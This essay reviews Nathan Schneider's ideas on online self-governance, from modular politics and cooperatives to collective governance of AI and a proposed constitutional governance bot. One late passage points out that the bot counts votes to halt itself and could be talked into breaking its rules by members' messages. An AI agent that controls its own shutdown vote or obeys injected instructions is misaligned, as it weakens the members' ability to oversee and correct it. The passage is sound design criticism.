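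The system runs inside an existing platform, such as a game or a social network. The platform's operators set up an Instance, which determines who can use the system and what it can control. Within the Instance, people form Orgs, groups that can contain smaller groups. Each Org adopts Modules, small programs that carry out procedures such as petitions or elections. A Module's settings, such as the length of a leader's term, are called Policies. One Module's output can serve as another's input, so people can combine simple Modules into complex procedures.

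As an illustration, take an invented forum with 2,000 members. Its moderators form a smaller Org, which has the power to delete posts. Three Modules would let members remove a moderator:

1. A petition Module collects signatures. Its Policies require 100 within fourteen days. When the hundredth member signs, it passes the moderator's name to the next Module.
2. A jury Module picks twelve members at random, leaving out moderators and anyone who signed. The jurors read both sides and vote, and eight votes are enough to convict.
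3. A membership Module receives the verdict and takes the moderator out of the moderators' Org. The power to delete posts belongs to that Org, so the moderator loses it immediately.

This is effective voice, because nobody has to persuade the founder to carry out the verdict. But the outcome depends heavily on the settings. Suppose that 60 percent of the eligible members want the moderator gone, and that jurors don't change their minds during the case. A jury of twelve will remove the moderator about 44 percent of the time if it needs eight votes, and about 67 percent of the time if it needs seven. Whoever can edit the Policies therefore has a great deal of power. A moderator who could edit them could avoid ever facing a jury by raising the signature threshold to 2,000.

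Schneider and colleagues imagine something similar in a group for sculpture fans who disagree about obscene pictures. A jury of five randomly chosen volunteers judges each flagged post. When some members complain of censorship, the group adds a bot that publishes how the juries voted, which shows members which rules are too vague. The story is invented, so it explains the design but isn't evidence that it works. Juries also don't guarantee good ends. Schneider notes in the book that Parler pioneered juries for content moderation, and he lists it among the networks that racist and authoritarian groups moved to.

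The most serious limit is that every permission ultimately comes from the platform's administrators, who decide what the Instance can do. Members could overrule a moderator, but the company could still take the whole arrangement away, and only a change in who owns the platform would end that power. Schneider and colleagues partly recognise this, since they call their proposal a complement to reforms of ownership and public policy. They also leave security for later work, so they have no defence yet against fake accounts signing petitions. They want an open standard that any platform could adopt, but they haven't yet worked out how to make it attractive to platforms.

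### What happened to the prototypes

Schneider's lab has built two programs along these lines. CommunityRule is a website where people write simple bylaws by dragging modules such as "board" or "election" into place and nesting them. They can publish the result in a public library, where others can copy and adapt it. The lab developed it with open-source projects and with mutual-aid groups formed early in the Covid-19 pandemic. CommunityRule would have given Schneider the bylaws template he lacked for his email list, but it would not have solved his other problem, because an administrator can ignore a document on another website.

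Modpol goes further and puts the procedures inside the software. It is an add-on for Minetest, an open-source game similar to Minecraft, and lets players form groups that make decisions through modules. It gives powers to groups instead of individuals. By default any member of a group can take any available action, so players who want an all-powerful administrator have to create one. New groups inside an existing group inherit its rules.

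Schneider recalls that he and his co-developer, Luke Miller, rewrote Modpol's code several times after finding in it the assumptions they were trying to escape. Strangers used the CommunityRule site in ways he had not expected. But he admits that neither program has gained "widespread or sustained traction among users", and he regards adoption as a useful test of whether an idea has filled a real gap.

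The result is hard to interpret. Perhaps few people want to write a constitution for their group chat, or perhaps they would if their chat app included the option. Decidim, a modular platform that Barcelona paid for, did spread to other governments. It offers assemblies, petitions, juries and participatory budgeting. But unlike a knitting forum, a city has staff, money and a legal duty to make decisions.

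The lab's more recent work relies on tools that other people maintain. *Collective Governance for AI*, an issue of MEDLab's newsletter, describes the *Open Social Network Cookbook* (2025), which came from a six-month programme for people starting online communities. Each participant wrote a "recipe" for building one on alternative social media such as Bluesky, Mastodon or Matrix. Schneider says they were trying to move their communities to tools under their own control. This aim is more modest than a new governance layer for the internet, and probably more achievable.

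Schneider also worries about where designers get their ideas. He and the political scientist Federica Carugati are building a database of how societies across history have governed themselves, a project they call governance archaeology. He suggests that designers who borrow a practice should talk to the descendants of the people who developed it, and perhaps pay them.

### Law and money

The last chapter turns to policy, since software is little use to people who can't legally organise or afford to run it. Schneider borrows the legal scholar Sanjukta Paul's idea that law allocates "coordination rights", deciding who may team up with whom. In many countries, antitrust rules have stopped platform workers from forming unions or cooperatives.

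Ra Criscitiello, who works for a healthcare union in California, tried to create a gig platform co-owned by its members, but it could not compete with investor-backed rivals. She then proposed the Cooperative Economy Act, a version of which reached the state legislature in 2021. Under the act, workers would join a federation of employee-owned cooperatives, elect the leaders, and bargain with the platforms through it. This would give workers leverage over pay, but the platforms' owners would still control the apps. To give users a say in that control, Schneider suggests that large platforms might have to put elected user representatives on their boards, as German companies do with workers.

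He also wants cooperatives to have better access to capital. In 2018 Uber and Airbnb asked American regulators for a way to give stock to their drivers and hosts, and the regulators in effect refused. The following year Schneider coined the phrase "exit to community" for startups that transfer ownership to their users instead of selling to a bigger company or going public. Changing securities law would remove one obstacle to this kind of ownership. But many of the earlier cooperative platforms did not last, and Schneider now says that he and other leaders of that movement had "over-promised" to people who were risking their livelihoods.

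Schneider's proposal with the best track record is cooperative and municipal broadband. In a poorly connected part of the Colorado foothills, neighbours run the Magnolia Road Internet Cooperative from a storage locker and learn to install and repair the equipment themselves. In the 1930s the federal government financed electric cooperatives that brought power lines to most of rural America, which private companies had not served. Many places now forbid cooperative or municipal broadband from competing with private firms. Schneider would lift these bans, and in the long term might even bar investors from owning physical internet infrastructure. But neighbours who want a connection share a clear interest, while members of a quarrelling forum may not, and owning the cable does not give people a say in how Facebook is run.

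His boldest idea is that platforms should keep Section 230's protection from liability only if they share power with their users. Companies currently lack a reason to adopt modular politics, and this would give them one. But someone, presumably a court or regulator, would have to judge whether a platform had shared enough power, and Schneider hopes to rely less on that kind of top-down authority.

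Mahnic thinks Schneider is naive about the state. After the Yellow Vest protests in France, President Macron's government set up citizens' assemblies, which Schneider cites as a case of those in power recognising their own limits. Mahnic sees the assemblies as part of Macron's "start-up nation", which gave management consultants and commercial startups a larger role in government. Her criticism is fair to the passage she quotes, but a few pages earlier Schneider calls the climate assembly largely advisory and says that most of the public saw it as an elite-driven show. He also notes, as Mahnic acknowledges, that democratic experiments in Barcelona shrank after the party behind them lost power. His own evidence suggests that governments share power under pressure and take it back when they can, which weakens the case for a strategy that asks them to give it up.

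### Many governments and limited attention

In the epilogue, Schneider looks beyond single communities to metagovernance, the governance of governance. He starts from an online map of Indigenous territories, which overlap instead of meeting at borders. Three nations' lands overlap where he lives, and their seasonal ways of life long allowed them to coexist there. He imagines people belonging to many overlapping self-governing groups in the same way, with nation states handing some of their work to these groups. DAOs already do a version of this by holding one another's tokens, so that a vote in one can cascade into others. The danger is that people outside a group can end up deciding its affairs. Schneider offers no procedure for settling such conflicts, and he says the book is not an orderly programme.

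More self-governing groups would also mean more meetings. Wood lists scale, user engagement and unwieldy decision-making among the concerns people have raised about online democracy in general, and notes that there are few direct critiques of the book. Schneider's use of subsidiarity partly addresses scale by keeping each group small, and juries help with slow decisions. If the invented forum held ten trials a year, an average member would serve on a jury about once in seventeen years, whereas a full vote on every case would call on all 2,000 members ten times a year.

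Engagement is the hardest of the three, and Schneider knows this from experience. In 2021 he became a "steward" of GitcoinDAO, which funds software projects, so that other members could delegate their votes to him. He could not keep up with the forum posts, chats and calls, and the only vote he remembers casting was in a test poll about pineapple pizza.

Schneider has since returned to the problem in *Online Governance Surfaces and Attention Economies* (Schneider, Nabben and colleagues, 2025), which uses three blockchain cases to develop heuristics for judging whether an organisation's use of its members' attention is appropriate, efficient and just. In *New Paper*, her summary of the work, Nabben writes that existing frameworks, including Ostrom's, take too little account of how people's attention is engaged and sustained. Schneider's earlier design, modular politics, was built on Ostrom's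 framework, so it has the same gap. The heuristics may help designers notice when they are asking too much of members, but they don't establish how much self-government people can keep up. When he shared the paper, Schneider asked whether taking part in many arenas of life at once is possible "or even desirable", a doubt he does not raise in the epilogue.

Justice is an especially difficult problem, because people with spare time will tend to govern those without it. Women and marginalised users already receive the worst abuse online, and self-government could give them extra work as well. Drawing on feminist economics, Schneider argues in the book that self-government is a burden mainly when nobody provides for the people doing it, so communities should give them time, information and money. France paid the members of its assemblies, but most online forums have no income to pay jurors.

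## How the ideas extend to AI

*Governable Spaces* contains little about artificial intelligence, and its index has no entry for it, though software might do some of the governing that members have no time for. In the introduction, Schneider mentions governments that use AI to find clusters of opinion among citizens, independently of political parties. In the best-known example, from Taiwan, people vote on short statements and the software groups those who voted alike, which can reveal points on which opposing camps agree. Schneider lists this among experiments that are mostly advisory, so officials learn more about what citizens think but don't have to act on it.

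In the first chapter, Schneider describes the bots of Internet Relay Chat, a system of chat rooms that dates from 1988. The people who ran a room used bots to post reminders, enforce the rules, and stay in the room so that nobody else could claim control of it. He sees these bots as forerunners of the algorithms that help govern today's platforms.

The fifth chapter opens with "Monsters Come Howling in Their Season", a 2019 short story by Cadwell Turnbull about islanders who depend on an AI called Common and govern it themselves. The story is set in an age of climate change. In later work, Schneider asks how people might govern the AI they depend on in the real world, and whether AI could help a community govern itself.

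### Breaking AI into layers

In January 2026 MEDLab announced *Collective Governance for AI: Points of Intervention*, a Metagov publication that Schneider had initiated and edited, with fifteen contributors. The contributors treat AI as a stack of layers, much as Schneider's governable stacks do with a community's other technology, and look for places where people could intervene. They compare this to making a hard maths problem manageable by breaking it into smaller ones. Their starting point is that most people encounter AI as a single product from an enormous company, which makes it easy to conclude that only such companies could control it.

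In the text, which MEDLab hosts, collective governance means practices that make "structures of power accountable to those affected by them". Voting for a board counts, and so does organising a union or holding a potluck. This is much broader than effective voice, since a potluck binds nobody. The contributors list several interventions for most layers, with projects that already exist. These are some of them:

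| Layer | What people could do | Existing project |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | Have public institutions design models | Apertus, a Swiss language model |
| Data | Pool data in a trust or cooperative that sets the terms of use | Transfer Data Trust |
| Training | Organise the workers who label training data | Techworker Community Africa |
| Context (what a model can look up) | Connect a local model to a community's own data | RooLLM |
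| Hosting | Run models on servers that members own | Cosy AI |
| Interfaces and use at work | Negotiate an agreement on AI for a whole industry | Settlement of the 2023–24 Hollywood strike |
| Public policy | Have citizens' assemblies set guidelines for areas such as healthcare | DemocracyNext's work on assemblies |

They also cover tuning, which adjusts a trained model before its release, as well as culture and the links between community-run systems.

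MIDATA, a Swiss health platform, illustrates the data layer. Trebor Scholz and Mark Esposito explain in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that patients own and govern the platform, which holds their medical information. Patients can look at the pooled data and decide democratically whether to share it for research. This is effective voice, because researchers cannot use the data if the patients refuse.

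A data cooperative's bargaining power depends on how scarce its data is. Medical records are hard to get elsewhere, but a cooperative of people who post recipes would have little to bargain with, because AI developers can copy recipes from the open web. Members would also struggle to remove their data from a model already trained on it. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources to AI and points out that copying a dataset doesn't use it up, but documenting it, hosting it and defending its licence all take labour. A data cooperative therefore needs rules about who does this work.

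A community can host a model without having to train one itself. Google, Alibaba and others publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) of some models, and anyone with a good enough computer can run a copy. In *An ant on sticks*, Schneider suggests that universities host such models themselves instead of signing a large contract with an AI company. Students could help maintain the servers and decide how to balance speed and capability against environmental impact. Encryption would prevent the system from retaining their data.

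Schneider's precedent for a campus AI service is BlitzMail, a homegrown email system at Dartmouth College. Students wrote their own programs for it, and one student group also built a directory, a marketplace and an election platform. But BlitzMail could not keep pace with the global email network, and in 2012 Dartmouth shut down its servers and moved to Microsoft. A commercial service could easily replace a campus AI service too, since commercial models improve much faster than email did.

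A community that hosts its own copy of a model can decide which model to run, what data to keep and when to replace the model, and the company that trained it cannot take the copy away. But the community's members had no part in choosing the training data or deciding how the model should behave. They can change some of its behavior by tuning it, if they have the skill and the equipment.

### What say do chatbot users have?

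Schneider does not apply his distinction between leaving, complaining and deciding to commercial chatbots, but the result is fairly clear. Users can cancel a subscription and try a rival, usually without losing any friends, so leaving is easier than in most online communities. They can also complain or rate an answer, and the company may take notice, but no published rule obliges it to. But users have no binding say, and cannot vote to change a model's rules, delay its release or remove the people in charge. Courts and legislatures can bind the company, but people have that power as citizens, whether or not they use the chatbot.

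It is less clear that this is a problem. Customers don't usually elect the people who run a business, and people who chat separately with the same model are hardly a community. Schneider's case for self-government depends partly on how much people lose by leaving, so it is weaker for chatbot users than for a Facebook group. It is stronger for people who cannot switch, such as employees whose boss has chosen the software, or the workers who label its training data. *Collective Governance for AI* includes interventions for both groups, which is an advantage of looking at the different layers of AI instead of only the chat window.

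In 2023 OpenAI offered to fund experiments in a "democratic process" for helping to set rules for its models, in which a broadly representative group would deliberate on questions such as how AI should present disputed views. The results were not binding. Farrell (2025), in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, objects that the questions also left out what matters most to the company's profits, such as who decides when to release a new version and who gets the money. The group would have had no power to act for the public and no duty to report back to it. In Schneider's terms, this is an organised form of affective voice.

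The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* contains more ambitious proposals for the companies that train the most advanced models. Schneider wrote it with Divya Siddarth, who co-founded the project, and Joal Stein, who works there. Their ideas include:

- Shares that give employees extra votes. When the biotech firm Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it gave employees a class of stock with ten times the voting rights of common stock.
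- A council of experts and members of the public, who would take turns serving and might hold a seat on the company's board.
- A "golden share", which would let an outside organisation block specific violations of the company's mission.

The employee shares and the golden share would clearly bind management. The council might not, because Schneider and his co-authors leave open whether companies would have to follow its decisions. If companies could ignore them, the council would have the same weakness as OpenAI's experiment. A single board seat would give the council a vote, but the other directors could outvote it.

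None of these would give ordinary users much direct power either. Schneider and his co-authors warn against relying on employees with a large financial stake to act in the public interest. *Collective Governance for AI* seems to have become more cautious about this too. An early draft said that worker governance and ownership of AI labs "could help ensure" that ethics came before profit, while the revised version only expresses the hope that they would.

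Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, argue that many such schemes start from a flawed idea of democracy. They say researchers on AI and democracy concentrate on random selection and reasoned discussion, and neglect the organised groups through which people compete for power. A randomly chosen panel usually disbands after giving its advice, but a union or political party lasts, so its members have reason to compromise and its opponents have reason to negotiate with it.

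One of their examples concerns an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but they had to include patients and donor families, who had a lot at stake and disagreed about what was fair. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. Their other example is ISAIAH, a coalition of faith and community groups in Minnesota, whose organisers meet for four hours every other Monday. When the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some of its members were furious and others approved. The coalition stayed together, which Farrell and Han attribute to the years its leaders had spent practising negotiation with one another.

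This counts against the council in *Shared Code*, and against relying heavily on juries, which Farrell and Han would keep in a supporting role. It counts much less against Schneider's wider programme, which has always included unions and cooperatives. ISAIAH's experience even supports his view that people learn to govern through regular practice. But these examples suggest that this practice takes years and needs people with a strong reason to stay, which most chatbot users don't have.

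### Governing without owning the computers

Scholz and Esposito go further than Schneider on ownership. They argue that a democratic AI "cannot simply rent space on the extraction stack", their name for the hardware, cloud services, models, labour and applications that a few companies control. They want workers, communities, cooperatives and public institutions to own every layer, from the minerals up, and to join these efforts into a "solidarity stack". Like Schneider, they look back to the electric cooperatives of the 1930s, which still supply about 42 million people in rural America. Their computing examples, such as the German hosting cooperative Hostsharing, are much smaller, and they acknowledge that these efforts are experimental and modest.

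The comparison with electricity works better for running models than for training them. Neighbours can put up a power line that serves only their own valley, and a cooperative can buy a server to run models for its own members. But training a leading model requires clusters of specialised chips that, according to Garrido-Merchán, only a handful of firms and states have. He lists this among the main constraints on governing AI as a commons.

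Schneider runs into a smaller version of the same problem at home. In his August 2026 essay *AI, I tried to love you*, he says that he uses models on his own computer for language practice and basic technical help. He also has several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, running on a small Raspberry Pi. The Pi stores their data, but he doesn't have the hardware for models capable enough to run the agents, so he rents that part from a cloud service and, by Scholz and Esposito's standard, is still renting space.

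A community can govern several layers of an AI system without owning large computers. It can set terms for the use of its data, choose which documents a model may consult, and run small models for simple tasks. It can also write its own tests of a model's behaviour, though it may be unable to make the developer fix the problems it finds. Larger open models need shared servers, which a university or a group of cooperatives might afford. Training a leading model needs far more money, most plausibly from a government. BigScience, a research collaboration, trained its open models using publicly granted supercomputer time, and Apertus also relied on public infrastructure.

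People can also gain control over how AI is used without owning it. Hollywood's actors went on strike and won contract terms on how studios could use AI, and those terms bind the studios whoever owns the model. Scholz and Esposito are right that people who rent are always exposed, because a company can raise its prices or withdraw its service. But a community that waited until it owned every layer of the technology would probably never start governing it.

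### A bot with a constitution

Schneider's second question, whether AI could help run a community, led him to change his mind about software. He calls the change "an about-face" in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, an essay from February 2026. He notes in *ETHBoulder talk published* that the essay is more or less the written version of a talk he gave at ETHBoulder, an Ethereum conference.

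He starts by dividing the mechanisms of government into two kinds. Deterministic ones always produce the same output from the same input. For example, 51 percent of the vote wins any majority-rules election. Nondeterministic ones depend on judgement, as when a judge presides over a case. In American government, he counts legislative elections and presidential impeachment as deterministic, and legislative debate, Supreme Court decisions, presidential authority and independent agencies as nondeterministic. Impeachment is only partly deterministic, because the number of votes needed to remove a president is fixed but senators have to judge the evidence.

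Reddit communities also combine judgement with mechanical rules. Moderators use judgement to decide on a policy and then program it into a feature called Automod, which applies it mechanically. If an Automod rule removes all posts from accounts less than a day old, it will remove a helpful newcomer's post along with the spam. The moderators then use judgement again to sort out the complaints.

Schneider used to think that the bottom layer, which controls who can do what on a server, had to be deterministic. Running a server takes expertise, so power shifts to the experts or their employers. Even in a cooperative such as Social.coop, the technical team sometimes carries out members' decisions slowly or not at all, though it is supposed to implement them. Modular politics would avoid this by having a program change the permissions as soon as a vote passed.

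He still thinks that idea has merit, but it has not spread as he had hoped. Such systems are hard to build, and people find ways to follow the rules while defeating their purpose. Complicated rules can also hand power back to the few experts who understand them.

Schneider now imagines each online community having a bot with administrative powers. Members would write its constitution in plain language, including voting rules and the community's values. The bot would work out how to apply it with the platform's existing features, so nobody would have to write a plugin for elections. Two developments suggested this idea to him. Anthropic shapes the behaviour of its model Claude partly through a "constitution", a plain-language document of nearly 30,000 words. And people were letting OpenClaw, an AI agent, operate their computers from ordinary written instructions, sometimes with chaotic results.

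Schneider proposes several checks on the bot. A supermajority of members could override it, and a platform could set a higher constitution that limits what each community's constitution may contain. He has also written a prototype, Govbot, for Mastodon. *Governance Constitution* (Schneider, 2026), its sample constitution, requires the bot to log every action and cite the clause that allows it. Members can appeal against an action, discuss it for at least three days and then vote, with two-thirds needed to halt or reverse it.

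The sample has some gaps. Amendments need at least three times as many votes for as against, but there is no minimum turnout, so in a forum of 2,000 members a vote of three to one could change the constitution after ten days. More seriously, the bot counts the votes, apparently including votes to halt it. Votes to halt the bot would be a much safer check if an ordinary program counted them and could cut off the bot's access, but this would bring back some of the deterministic base that Schneider hoped to do without. Members also write to the bot in the same language as its instructions, so someone might be able to get it to break the rules.

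Even with the bot, the server's administrator still holds power over the community. The sample constitution leaves the administrator with "ultimate technical control" if the bot malfunctions. That is sensible in an emergency, but LambdaMOO's wizards kept the same power. A forum that used a commercial model would also depend on the company behind it. If the forum chose Claude, for example, its members could amend their own constitution but not Anthropic's. Schneider suggests that a well-written constitution could compensate for biases from a model's training, but he offers no test of this.

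He was reluctant to reach this conclusion, and notes that research at Metagov suggests AI may merely replace the work of governing with the work of managing bots. His household has since tried the technical side on a small scale. In his August essay, Schneider describes how an agent runs a server for his children's favourite game, Luanti, and they control it by chat instead of typing commands. It works fairly well, though the agent sometimes gets the settings wrong and needs a reminder. Such a mistake does little harm in a game, but a bot that wrongly banned someone could cut them off from their friends.

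Schneider's overall verdict on AI in the essay is "Meh". He says a better model might change his mind, but he wouldn't hand over his community's water supply and power grid to find out. He is mostly judging AI as a tool for his own work and home life, and he does not withdraw the idea of constitutional agents.
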